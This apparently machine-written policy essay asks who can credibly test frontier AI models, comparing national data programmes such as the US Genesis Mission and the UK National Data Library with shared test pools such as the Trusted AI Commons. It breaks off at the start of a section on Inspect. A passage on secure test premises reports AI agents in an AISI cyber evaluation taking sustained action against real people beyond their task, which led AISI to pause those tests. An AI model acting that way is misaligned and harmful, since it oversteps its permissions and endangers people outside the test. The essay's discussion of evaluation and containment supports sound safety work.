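# Shared Safety-Test Data and National Data Programmes: Who Can Credibly Test Frontier AI

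## What a test for dangerous behaviour needs, and two ways to govern its data

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies build them. A model that can plan experiments or write software may also be able to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give this kind of help. Testers often combine it with red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it misbehaves or how its safeguards fail. Companies run such tests on their own models, and since 2023 governments have run them too.

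AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the British science and technology department that tests frontier models, often before their release. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is industry's main contact in the American government for testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose web page for the center now gives its official name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") links the testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

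Governments pay for some AI datasets to give one country an advantage, mostly for training models, and for others as shared resources for testing models. The choice affects who can credibly test a frontier model, and the parts of an actual test help show why.

### From question to score

OpenAI published a small evaluation of this kind in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI started with 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a dataset about laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes a common published procedure with a serious error planted in it, reports what happened when someone followed it, and asks for a fix. OpenAI removed the answer options so that a model had to write its own reply, which is harder and closer to what a person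 at a laboratory bench would want from it.

A question might describe a recipe for copying DNA with one temperature set far too low, and a final gel that came out blank. The right answer is to raise that temperature. The tester sends each question to the model and marks the reply against an answer key. The score is the share of correct replies.

A model's score of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how people score. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, the experts' consensus scored 54%, and every model OpenAI tested scored below both. The test has only 108 questions, so chance alone can move a score near 50% by about nine points either way. A score of 45% would therefore not be enough to establish that a model is better than the median expert.

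Models have since passed thresholds of this kind. AISI wrote two private question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, with expert baselines of 48% and 38%. In 2024, it tested a model that beat biology PhD holders for the first time, and the best models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended science questions by up to 60%. However, AISI's experts included "equivalent professionals" as well as PhD holders. Some of these professionals qualified through four or more years in biosecurity policy, and they are easier to beat on laboratory technique than OpenAI's bench scientists are. The scores also measure only knowledge, and a person with a good answer would still have to obtain materials and do the work.

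To produce even this modest number, a tester needs five things. The first is evaluation data: the questions, tasks, simulated environments, attack prompts and answer keys. The second is experts who know the right answers, to write the key and to take the test themselves. The third is access to the model, which can range from sending ordinary queries to using a version with its safeguards removed. OpenAI had all the access it wanted because the models were its own, but an outsider has to ask unless the model is open-weight. The fourth is computing power. A hundred short questions need little, but a test needs more when an agent (a model that acts over many steps with software tools) works for hours inside a simulated network and the run has to be repeated many times.

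The last need is secure premises, which have to keep dangerous questions from getting out and, in tests of agents, contain the model as well. In one of its cyber evaluations, AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which went beyond anything in their task, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October 2026 AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests, and could resume most of the work. A country that receives a free set of cyber tasks from a partner still has to build such premises.

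### Training data and evaluation data

A model learns from training data, and testers then use evaluation data to test it. Unlike training data, a test set loses its value once developers train on it. A model that has seen the questions, or close copies of them, can reproduce the answers, which makes its score misleading. This is called contamination. The usual defence is a held-out test set, whose items the owner keeps secret so that no developer can train on them.

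National programmes mostly concern training data. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* the US government calls high-quality data "a national strategic asset", warns that adversaries have raced ahead in amassing scientific data, and sets the goal of building the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. Its data measures include quality standards for data used in model training and a possible programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands for use in future biological models. The plan covers testing separately, with guidelines from NIST and CAISI, sites for trying out AI systems, and meetings of testers at least twice a year. Shared programmes such as the Trusted AI Commons, an international pool of test resources, focus on testing instead. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, the Substack writer guywj complains that most policy documents never distinguish datasets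 by purpose.

National training data and shared tests still meet in three places.

Sensitive national data can supply the answers for a test. OpenAI's 108 questions are based on published procedures, so a model's training data may have included the correct version of each one. A state laboratory's unpublished records of which procedures failed, and why, would yield questions whose answers no model could have looked up. But if the state gives those records to its own firms as training data, the records can no longer be used to test those firms' models.

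Withholding data from training can limit what a model learns, so the people who assemble a genome collection for biological models partly decide what those models will be able to do. Leaving out the most dangerous organisms may reduce the hazard before anyone runs a test, but only to the extent that the same knowledge is hard to get elsewhere.

The remaining connection between national data programmes and safety testing is that they draw on some of the same money and experts. The Action Plan has the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation both build secure computing for restricted federal data and fund test sites. NIST, which houses CAISI, has also signed an agreement with the Department of Energy to contribute to the Genesis Mission, the department's national programme of AI for science, in fields that include biotechnology. This overlap could take experts away from testing,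 since a biologist curating training data has less time to write test questions. Showing that any test has suffered would require budget and staffing figures.

### Commons, open data and "hoarding"

Who may use a dataset is a separate choice from what the dataset is for. A national strategic dataset is data that a state funds or assembles mainly to give its own firms, scientists or agencies an advantage. A public data commons is a pool that many parties may use under jointly agreed rules. The GovLab's *Launch* (2025), an announcement from a research group on data governance, defines data commons as "collaboratively governed ecosystems" for the responsible sharing of data across sectors. Under the group's blueprint, participants write their rules into a formal agreement. The GovLab has training in mind as much as any other use, so a commons can hold training data, and a single state can keep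 test questions to itself, as AISI does with its two sets.

A commons differs from open data in who controls access. Under EU law, as *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing* explains, public bodies must publish their documents for anyone to reuse, commercially or not, with no exclusive licence and no charge beyond costs. A body that publishes on those terms cannot choose who downloads the data. Members of a commons can control access by appointing a custodian, the body that physically holds the data and decides who may use it, and by requiring vetted access, which limits use to people or organisations that have passed a check and have a stated need. Test questions about pathogens or network attacks usually cannot be published openly, so a commons with restricted access may be the only way to share them.

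Critics describe the national approach as hoarding. Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies data governance at George Washington University, argues in *Could a Global “Wicked Problems Agency” Incentivize Data Sharing?* (2023) that governments and large companies "often hoard data and only occasionally share it", which prevents others from using it on problems that cross borders. Chatham House objects instead that "national strategic data repositories" multiply the privacy risks to the people whose data they contain, especially where data protection law is weak. "National strategic dataset" is a better term than "hoarding" for dangerous test material, because "hoarding" implies that the holder has no good reason to keep the data, and in this case there often is one.

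Defenders of national data speak of security and independence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, set out the usual motives: protecting critical systems from foreign disruption, capturing economic value, getting models that work in local languages and under local law, and gaining influence over international rules. A defence ministry that analyses military data on a foreign company's cloud has a real worry about leaks. Tanner and colleagues judge these aims "often legitimate", but warn that they can become a cover for protectionism and lead to duplicated or wasted investment. They also conclude that full independence is out of reach for almost any country. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell AI services across borders, are donors to Brookings, as the study itself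 discloses.)

Even guywj, who wants states to use data as leverage, concedes that this approach has limits. He or she argues that a dataset handed over once loses its leverage when the training run ends, and that only data partners must keep coming back for gives lasting power. The datasets a nation can most easily own are often less useful, while some of the most powerful, such as the Protein Data Bank, grew out of global collaboration. American policy also supports some open sharing, as the Action Plan tells agencies to reward researchers who release good datasets publicly.

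In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), Aaronson separates policies designed to advance domestic AI from policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, "with or without direct intent". She calls only the second kind "AI nationalism". This distinction is more useful than asking whether a state is hoarding. Because it depends on how a policy affects people abroad, a privacy law can count as AI nationalism and a subsidy for a national dataset need not.

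She applies this to data-sharing schemes in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025). She writes that such schemes can distort trade if they exclude foreigners, but don't have to. Japan declares its data spaces open to foreign companies. The EU says anyone may join its data spaces, but it designed them to make data exchangeable among EU entities. The most extreme cases are "beggar thy neighbour" policies, a term the economist Joan Robinson used in the 1930s for measures that benefit one nation at the expense of others. Aaronson calls her cases selective and incomplete, and the economic studies she reviews have conflicting findings on whether such policies help or hurt domestic innovation. Her distinction is therefore more useful for classifying policies than for predicting their results.

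It also needs adjusting for test data, because Aaronson is thinking about trade. A foreign laboratory denied a training set may build a worse model, but a foreign government denied a test set may be unable to check a model its citizens already use. Not every restriction singles out foreigners, however. A custodian who refuses to publish questions about pathogens keeps them from domestic users too. The important distinction is between a rule based on the hazard, which admits any tester who can pass the security check, and one based on the tester's nationality.

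### What makes a test credible

Access to the data does not make anyone believe the result. For that a test has to meet five conditions.

The tester must be competent. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If the tester does this badly, a dangerous model scores low and the tester reports it as harmless. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Network's first guidance document, which covers elicitation, choice of benchmarks, model settings, scoring and logging. Competence is scarce even among the Network's members. The French national institute advises testers who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise to decide first what decision the test will inform, then run a light test, and go deeper only if a signal appears.

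The tester must also be independent of anyone with a stake in the result. OpenAI's test of its own models was competent, and no outsider could have had better access, but OpenAI was assessing its own products. AISI is not part of any company. However, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over models and relies on their goodwill. The paper credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, so this arrangement has produced results. But a tester that relies on companies for future access has a reason to be tactful about what it finds.

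Independence from governments also matters, at least to other governments. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), focused it more on the potential of commercial AI while keeping its work on safety and vulnerabilities. Its present name fits President Trump's campaign to have everyone call AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). Although a new name does not alter test results, a rival government could reasonably want a second opinion before accepting CAISI's verdict on an American or Chinese model.

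To be valid, the test set must measure the ability in question, and the model must not have seen it. Alongside the 108 questions, OpenAI ran 350 virology questions from SecureBio that were fully held out. When the models could browse the web, OpenAI blocked certain sites, used a classifier to flag cheating and had people review every flagged run. These precautions were sensible, but OpenAI ran the questions itself, so their secrecy depended partly on its own discipline.

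Testers need enough access to the model to support the claims they make. If a tester sends ordinary queries and the model refuses to answer, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model could do without them. To make claims about the underlying capability, the tester needs a version with the safeguards off, and only the developer of a closed model can provide one.

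Finally, others must be able to check the result, which can conflict with the other conditions. The easiest way to let people check a score is to publish the questions, but this contaminates the test and, in biology or cyber, may help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece for the Network, argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" for weapons-related and cyber datasets and for methods of defeating safeguards. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was well designed, but not whether its answer key was correct. To check the answers, a government has to get permission to see the questions or write and run its own test.

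## Judging a national dataset built for advantage

Governments promote national data programmes by announcing discoveries, growth and better public services. They rarely announce that they are keeping data from other countries, and they put the access rules in contracts and guidance that few people read. Four questions are enough to sort most programmes: what purpose is written into the founding text, who may use the data, who is shut out, and has anyone set aside money or data for testing models?

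The founding text matters more than speeches about it because officials have to spend and report according to it. Who may use the data and who is shut out are separate questions, because a programme can be open to "researchers" in general but exclude most of the world's researchers through its funding rules. "Testing" can mean checking that the data are accurate, that a model does good science or that a product works before sale. None of these is a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it helps to know exactly what a programme will test before giving it credit.

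### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission in November 2025. The White House's founding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), places America in "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. The data's stated purpose is to serve national advantage by training scientific foundation models, which researchers can adapt to many tasks, and agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

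The order requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users, and uniform rules on classification, privacy and export control for outside collaborators. The department first showed the platform publicly in July 2026. It will give researchers, national laboratories and industry partners access to both frontier models and laboratory datasets, according to *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* (Bordoloi, 2026).

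A single login will not give access to every dataset, though. *DOE Data Days 2026*, a slide presentation by Dana Grisham (2026), a co-lead of the Genesis data team, describes a federated system in which each dataset's owner keeps control of access. Grisham lists data use agreements, including those among the department's own sites, as a major challenge, along with "mosaic effects", where datasets that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive when combined. A scientist who wanted to build a test from laboratory records would probably have to negotiate with each owner separately.

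The Department of Energy's template contracts for Genesis awards, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), bar foreign entities from being awardees or subawardees unless the department grants a waiver. Foreign entities include organisations not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States, international organisations, and foreign governments with all their agencies. A separate clause excludes anyone under the control of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Belarus or another country of concern. All work must take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise.

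Under these rules, the American subsidiary of a British software company could receive Genesis money, subject to a security review, but AISI would need a waiver because it is part of a foreign government. It would need a second waiver to do its share of the work in London. However, the contracts govern awards, not every use of the data, and under the order the president's science adviser must look for opportunities for international collaboration.

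Japan has already joined this way. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes a plan for each country to invest $500 million over five years, with eleven joint teams working on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and automated laboratories. Japan also belongs to the Network, so the two governments could in principle add a joint team on testing models, which is not among the fields they announced in June 2026.

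The most intuitive argument for national data is probably the one in the founding order, that it will multiply the return on taxpayers' investment in research. Americans paid for decades of experiments at the national laboratories. If the government publishes the results, a foreign company that paid nothing for them can train a model on them and sell it to Americans. Governments answer to their own voters, and most voters would consider this a bad deal.

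But the argument is a better case for charging foreigners than for excluding them, and Japan is paying. It also overlooks that a dataset reserved for American companies benefits their shareholders first, and that the public gains only if the companies turn it into something good or cheap. The public, which paid for the data, is also exposed to dangerous models wherever they are built. If a Japanese institute finds that a popular model gives real help with a pathogen, Americans benefit from that finding too. These are reasons to spend some of the money on tests and let allied testers use them, but not reasons for Genesis to open its archives.

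Genesis includes model testing. According to the Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the team creates "open tools and benchmarks" to test each model's robustness, generalisability, scientific validity and safety. The fact sheet does not define safety or give a budget. It concerns the models that Genesis itself builds and uses, so these tests may reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when members of the public use it.

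Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) give a better idea of what such testing might involve, though they are a weak guide to official policy because an AI agent appears to have compiled part of them. The slides recommend giving an agent more autonomy only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Evaluators would judge whether the agent chose the right tools, kept within its permissions and recovered honestly from failures. The suggested methods include red-teaming. These tests would establish whether an agent is a trustworthy laboratory assistant, but they would not measure whether the same model could help an amateur culture a virus.

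The founding order has no clause on dangerous-capability evaluation, and the annual report it requires covers the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 agencies and listed 18 national challenges. None of the challenges is about testing AI models. The closest would use AI to detect biological threats and trace their source. NIST (2026) is contributing through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, neither of which is CAISI.

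Private money does not obviously fill the gap. Technology companies have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis Mission Consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*), and the Department of Energy plans a consortium working group on developing and validating models. But the donors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a tester who relied on their credits to examine their models would have a worse version of AISI's independence problem.

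It is also unclear how much funding, if any, Genesis takes from other research. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. The legal research group LawAI has called the order a timely chance to modernise oversight of "dual-use" science, meaning science that can do harm as well as good. A testing mandate would fit naturally into that oversight.

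The contracts already leave some room for one. Their definition of an "AI artifact" includes test and evaluation suites, so a team that writes a good biology test with Genesis money must settle who has rights in it. The template also gives the government unlimited rights in all data that the team delivers, including the right to let others use them for any purpose. On those terms the department could apparently hand a test suite to CAISI, or to AISI, without asking the team again. (Awards can come with either an open or a proprietary appendix on data rights, and the proprietary one could narrow this.)

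Timing is the bigger obstacle. In its guidance, the Department of Energy asks Genesis teams to publish their data in community repositories when a project ends, which is good for science but makes the data useless as a held-out test set. The department has also invited outside groups to contribute to future rounds of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and its examples of contributions include benchmarks. Training on those benchmarks would contaminate them, though using them to measure progress would do no harm. A funder who wants both science and tests should set aside a secret portion of each dataset before anyone trains on the data or publishes it.

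### Biological data and the argument from China

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, wants the Department of Energy to build something similar for biology. The NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* describes American biological data as scattered across agencies, universities and companies in incompatible formats, so a researcher may need months to answer one question. The proposed Web of Biological Data would give researchers a single point of entry. A national laboratory would manage the Web, spend two years working out how existing datasets could fit together, and then begin connecting it to all data from federally funded research.

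Other recommendations cover the data itself. NIST would define "AI-ready" data, which would have to come in raw form and be accessible to software within a year of collection. The Department of the Interior would sequence the genomes of plants, animals, fungi and bacteria, starting in five national parks, then twenty more, then other federal land. The National Science Foundation would set up automated "cloud labs" that could produce biological data in bulk.

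The stated aim is to "cement" America's global lead in biotechnology, and the commission has training in mind throughout. It lists the Web's functions as giving access to data, hosting new data, maintaining analysis tools and enforcing common standards, but does not include testing models. The proposed access rules are more moderate than the language about China suggests. Safeguards would be proportionate to the sensitivity of the data, so a plant genome would have lighter controls than someone's medical records. This is close to a hazard-based rule, which others have tried to make precise for dangerous biology with Biosecurity Data Levels.

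In March 2026 members of both parties introduced two bills along these lines in both chambers: America's Living Library Act (S.4023 in the Senate, H.R.7832 in the House) and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S.4069 and H.R.7907). The NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* says they aim to help collect, curate and standardise biological data for AI. A standards bill would be an easy place to require that part of every large dataset stay out of training.

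The commission's position on China is much stricter. The NSCEB's *Block China from Obtaining Sensitive U.S. Biological Data* urges Congress to make sure that China cannot obtain bulk and sensitive biological data from the United States, and to add new powers if the present ones prove too weak. It argues that the Chinese government could use such data to link people to their genetic information, track their susceptibility to disease, or improve the performance of its soldiers. It is also hard to know in advance which data are sensitive. Scientists once thought data on gut microbes were harmless, but later found that the microbes carry signatures that can identify individuals.

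*Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, by Christopher Nye and Sun, describes the case of BGI, a Chinese genomics company that has sold a prenatal test in at least 52 countries. By BGI's own figures, 8.4 million women have taken the test. Reuters reported in 2021 that BGI had developed it with Chinese military institutions and that China's national gene bank held genomic data on more than 500 women tested abroad. BGI denies giving data from the test to the authorities for security or defence purposes. But Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so foreign patients have little to rely on except BGI's own assurance.

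The risk of abuse is the strongest reason for keeping data at home. Where a government can compel a recipient to hand over data, the recipient's nationality is a reasonable proxy for that risk. But this argument applies only to some data and some countries, and does not justify barring a Canadian institute from seeing the results of a fusion experiment. It also has little bearing on evaluation data, because a test of whether a model can help make a weapon seldom needs anyone's medical records. Such a test is sensitive because of what its questions contain, whatever the user's nationality.

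Defenders of national data also argue that rivals do the same, and China's rules support their claim. Since 1998, China has required approval to send human genetic material abroad. Its 2019 regulations extended the controls to data as well as samples, and prohibit foreign organisations from collecting or preserving Chinese genetic resources. When Chinese and foreign scientists collaborate, the Chinese side must receive a full copy of the data. Draft rules of May 2026 would require researchers to deposit such data with the China National Center for Bioinformation before disclosing them abroad in a paper or at a conference. The center's main archive already holds over 100 petabytes.

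America's GenBank, by contrast, gives its genetic sequences to anyone without restriction. As Nye and Sun put it, Chinese researchers can use American data freely, while foreigners cannot get Chinese human data on remotely comparable terms. A country that stays open in this position gives away an input to a strategic industry and gets nothing back, and appeals to the spirit of science are a weak answer to that problem.

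China also plans to organise data for AI on a larger scale. Its 2026 Five-Year Plan, as quoted by the NSCEB, calls for a "national data resource system" tailored to sectors such as energy, manufacturing and health, along with a framework for the responsible use of AI training data. The plan also directs the creation of an internal network of biological data. The commission describes both as similar to its own proposals and accuses China of "running the NSCEB's playbook". Since the commission had used China's practices to justify those proposals, each country can now cite the other's programme to justify its own.

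Critics of national data warn that one country's restrictions provoke matching ones elsewhere. The history of genetic data only partly supports this warning. China's controls came 26 years before any broad American limits, so American limits cannot have provoked them. China later tightened its controls largely in response to domestic events, including the 2018 scandal when the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

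There is a better case that Chinese restrictions led to American ones, though the reaction was slow. Washington began to restrict bulk genomic transfers to countries of concern in 2024, and since April 2025 it has prohibited sending them human genomic data on as few as 100 Americans, even in anonymised form. The commission cites China's lack of reciprocity as part of its case for going further. The Chinese draft of May 2026 came after the American limits, but it also continues much older plans, so the sequence alone is weak evidence that the limits prompted it. Restrictions do seem to give an argument to people on the other side who already want restrictions. That is a real drawback, but the effect is less automatic than the critics suggest.

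Even if China keeps its data closed, America would not necessarily gain by doing the same. In *Prepared Statement of Edward H. You*, written for a congressional commission on China, the biotechnology consultant Edward You (2026) agrees that biological data are a strategic asset but says the problem "does not require restrictive measures". In his view, the advantage depends on who builds the systems that can learn from the data, and records of clinical trials and manufacturing may be worth more than genomes. If he is right, a country could restrict access to its gene banks and still fall behind.

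The argument from rivalry is even weaker for test data. American firms may lose out if a rival trains on American genomes and builds a better product, but everyone gains if a rival tests its own models properly, because it is then less likely to release one that helps terrorists. The exception is a secret test set, since a hostile laboratory could train its models to pass it or learn from it what another government fears. That is a good reason to withhold the questions from that laboratory, but not from allied testers. China's refusal to share human genomes has no bearing on whether AISI should see an American cyber test.

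### The UK's National Data Library

A programme can call data a strategic asset without being built to exclude. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a January progress update, uses the phrase in its opening line, but most of the document is about public services. The government has backed the library with over £100 million. Its first five projects would help identify households that need support with energy bills, reduce paperwork for people with long-term illnesses, match social care to demand, make legal records from the National Archives usable by AI systems, and help businesses plan around the weather.

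Under the plans in the update, care providers would use one project and small businesses another, and the government hopes that good data will make Britain "a natural home for scientists, innovators and AI developers". The update states no rule on nationality, so the library would hardly count as AI nationalism so far under Aaronson's test, which is whether a policy hampers foreigners. If there are exclusions, they will be in the access terms for individual datasets. The most sensitive data are the health records in a related service, to which the government and the Wellcome Trust have committed up to £600 million.

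The January update does not mention testing AI models either, which is a little surprising because the money goes to the department that houses AISI. The government is pairing Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, with Genomics England's secure research environment so that scientists can run AI models on large private datasets without taking the data away. A tester needs much the same arrangement to run a model on questions that must not leave a secure site. A modest share of the budget could pay for AISI to use it without changing the library's purpose.

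### Two proposals from outside government

The GenAI Collective, a non-profit network of founders, researchers and investors, suggested a National Data Store in a comment on the US AI Action Plan. NITRD (2025), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published the comment. The store's aim is "dominance over China". It would combine federal datasets with data from companies, with personal details removed, and an independent board modelled on the Federal Reserve's would run it. Companies would have to contribute data to get access, and federal contractors would have to contribute regardless. Access would be open to firms and citizens with "appropriate security clearance", and the pilot schemes to approved American start-ups and research institutions.

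The proposal usefully addresses cost, another main argument for national data. Good data is expensive to make. The Collective estimates that collecting, cleaning and organising data takes up about 80% of data science. If anyone can use the result for free, each company will wait for someone else to pay, and the data may never be made. A government that funds a dataset and reserves it for its own firms at least gives them a reason to support the spending.

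However, the Collective's own remedy weakens the case for a national limit. Requiring users to contribute deals with free riders of any nationality, and a Korean hospital that supplies good records contributes as much as one in Ohio. The security clearance is what excludes foreign users, and it rests on the separate argument about abuse. The contribution rule could also keep out useful participants, such as small safety organisations. They have no corporate data to offer, so they would depend on the pilots for research institutions unless the board accepted test questions or test results as contributions.

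The store would allow some testing through the Collective's proposed "AI product trials", in which developers could try new tools on real data before wide release, especially in energy, defence and health care. Such a trial might usefully show that a diagnostic system fails on older patients. It would not show whether a model can help someone attack a hospital's network, and the proposal sets nothing aside for testing that.

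The second proposal is to obtain training data from abroad. In rebuilding.tech's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, Tim Hwang and Josh Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, start from the premise that leading developers have already used most of the public web. They want the US Trade Representative to negotiate with friendly governments for data on health, science, heavy industry, telecommunications and transport. The agreements could include exceptions to local privacy and intellectual property rules. A presidential commission of model developers would advise on which data to pursue. The deals would be exclusive where possible, to deny the data to geopolitical rivals.

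This would be a strange alliance for the partner country, which might lose the ability to test models on its own data. Suppose Kenya granted American developers exclusive use of its hospital records. A model trained on those records might serve Kenyan patients better than any other. But Kenya's own testing body, a member of the Network, might be unable to use the records to check that model, or to share them with a European institute that wanted to repeat the check. The proposal is not intended to support testing and makes no exception for testers. A negotiator could fix this with one clause that reserves part of the data for evaluation and lets the partner's institute hold it. The partner has the most leverage to ask for this clause before it signs.

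### The programmes against the four questions

The purposes below come from founding texts where those exist, and otherwise from proposals or published summaries.

| Programme | Stated purpose | Who may use the data | Who is shut out | Money or data for testing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Faster science and American technological dominance | Vetted researchers, national laboratories and industry partners | Foreign entities cannot receive awards without a waiver; stricter bar on countries of concern | Benchmarks for its own models, including for "safety"; no dangerous-capability mandate in the order |
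| Web of Biological Data (proposed) | American lead in biotechnology | Researchers, with controls that depend on sensitivity | China, for bulk and sensitive data, under separate advice | None among its listed functions |
| China's national data resource system (planned) | Data for AI in sectors such as energy and health | Depends on rules for each sector | Depends on rules for each sector | The quoted directive concerns training data |
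| China's human genetic data rules | State control of a national resource | Chinese institutions; foreigners through approved collaboration | Foreign bodies cannot collect or preserve the material | The rules concern custody and export |
| UK National Data Library | Public services, growth, research and AI | Varies by project | No nationality rule in the January 2026 update | None in the January 2026 update |
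| National Data Store (proposed) | American dominance in AI | Contributing companies, cleared citizens and approved research institutions | Non-contributing companies and anyone without clearance | Product trials; nothing for dangerous capabilities |
| Trade deals for foreign data (proposed) | Training data for American developers | American developers | Geopolitical rivals, and possibly other third countries | None |

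## Judging and funding a shared pool of test resources

A shared pool of test resources exists only for testing, so it fails if nobody can use it to test a model, whereas a national data programme can deliver what it promised without supporting any testing. Pools are easy to announce because a government can endorse one without paying for it or contributing anything. To judge whether a pool works, a funder should find out what it contains, who maintains it, who pays for it, who may use it, and whether anyone has tested a frontier model with it.

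That last point is the hardest to fake. A pool can have a secretariat, a website and a long list of supporters before it has a single usable test, but a published score from a tester who ran one of the pool's tests on a current model shows that the test exists and its instructions work. Maintenance matters almost as much, because the software breaks when companies change how outsiders connect to their models, and questions stop being informative once every model answers nearly all of them correctly.

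### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is probably the best-known attempt by governments to build a shared pool of test resources. An early version appeared in December 2025, when India's technology ministry and the university IIT Madras planned a meeting in Chennai about an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". The commons was meant to share datasets, benchmarks and governance resources, according to New Kerala's *India's AI Safety Push* (2025). By the time India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the name no longer included "safety" or "the Global South".

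The summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) describes the Commons in one sentence, as a "voluntary and non-binding" platform that brings together benchmarks, tools and other technical help for any country to use and adapt to its own needs. The governing text is a separate document, the *Framework for the Trusted AI Commons*, which appears in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents. The framework is therefore the best starting point for anyone considering funding the Commons.

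According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but often lack the tools, technical support and institutions to apply them. The framework is meant to address this with an open, federated repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. Anyone can use it, but it is intended particularly for countries with few resources.

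In a federated repository, contributors normally keep their own resources and the shared platform points users to them. If Singapore contributed a red-teaming tool, a Nigerian official about to buy a chatbot for a public service could find it through the Commons, get it from Singapore and adapt it to Nigerian law. Neither country would have to change its regulations to match the other's. This arrangement is cheap and politically easy because nobody hands over an asset. But Singapore remains responsible for the tool's quality, and if it stops updating the tool, the Nigerian official will find that it no longer runs.

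The central organisation is small. India hosts a "light-touch" secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and voluntary networks of contributors supply the material. As of February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons, among them Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK. Five of those countries also belong to the Network, so the Commons could draw on experienced testers if they can spare the time.

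The United States did not endorse the Commons, but it, China and Russia all endorsed the summit declaration, which "recognizes" the Commons. A funder should be careful with claims about how many countries support the Commons, because the declaration has about four times as many endorsements.

The similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, another product of the summit, is a different project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes it as a platform for copying and scaling up successful uses of AI. A hospital could use it to learn how another country used AI to read X-rays, but it has little to offer someone who wants to test a model.

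The Trusted AI Commons began collecting material through a public call for open-source tools. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the call at the summit with AISI, the Indian hosts, Mozilla, the French developer Mistral AI and ROOST, a non-profit that builds online safety tools. Developers had until 31 March 2026 to submit tools for assessing or monitoring AI systems. The organisers promised to feature selected tools in an existing OECD catalogue and to use the submissions to "inform" the Commons. That wording does not make clear whether a tool in the catalogue is also in the Commons.

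The catalogue does not settle the matter. In late August 2026 the front page of the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* showed twenty entries and did not mention the Commons. Fewer than half would help anyone test how a model behaves. Two that would help are a Norwegian toolkit for red-teaming in several languages and a Salesforce benchmark for customer-management agents. The others include a tool for spotting unusual water use in Amazon's buildings and a Greek guide to writing prompts. One entry concerns weapons and hacking, but it describes Amazon's evaluation of its own model, Nova Premier. The OECD says that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the entries.

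The Commons has a framework, a host, supporters and a way of collecting tools, but neither the declaration nor CPPR's account gives a budget. Neither CPPR nor the OECD catalogue identifies a frontier model tested with the Commons' resources. Before paying, a funder could reasonably ask the secretariat for the test sets it has added since February, the name of each one's maintainer, and a published result for at least one current model. If the secretariat cannot supply them, a small grant to produce the first such result would be worth more than general support.

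### Inspect and its shared tests

A single government has produced a pool that is easier to judge. In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, under an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change or build on it.

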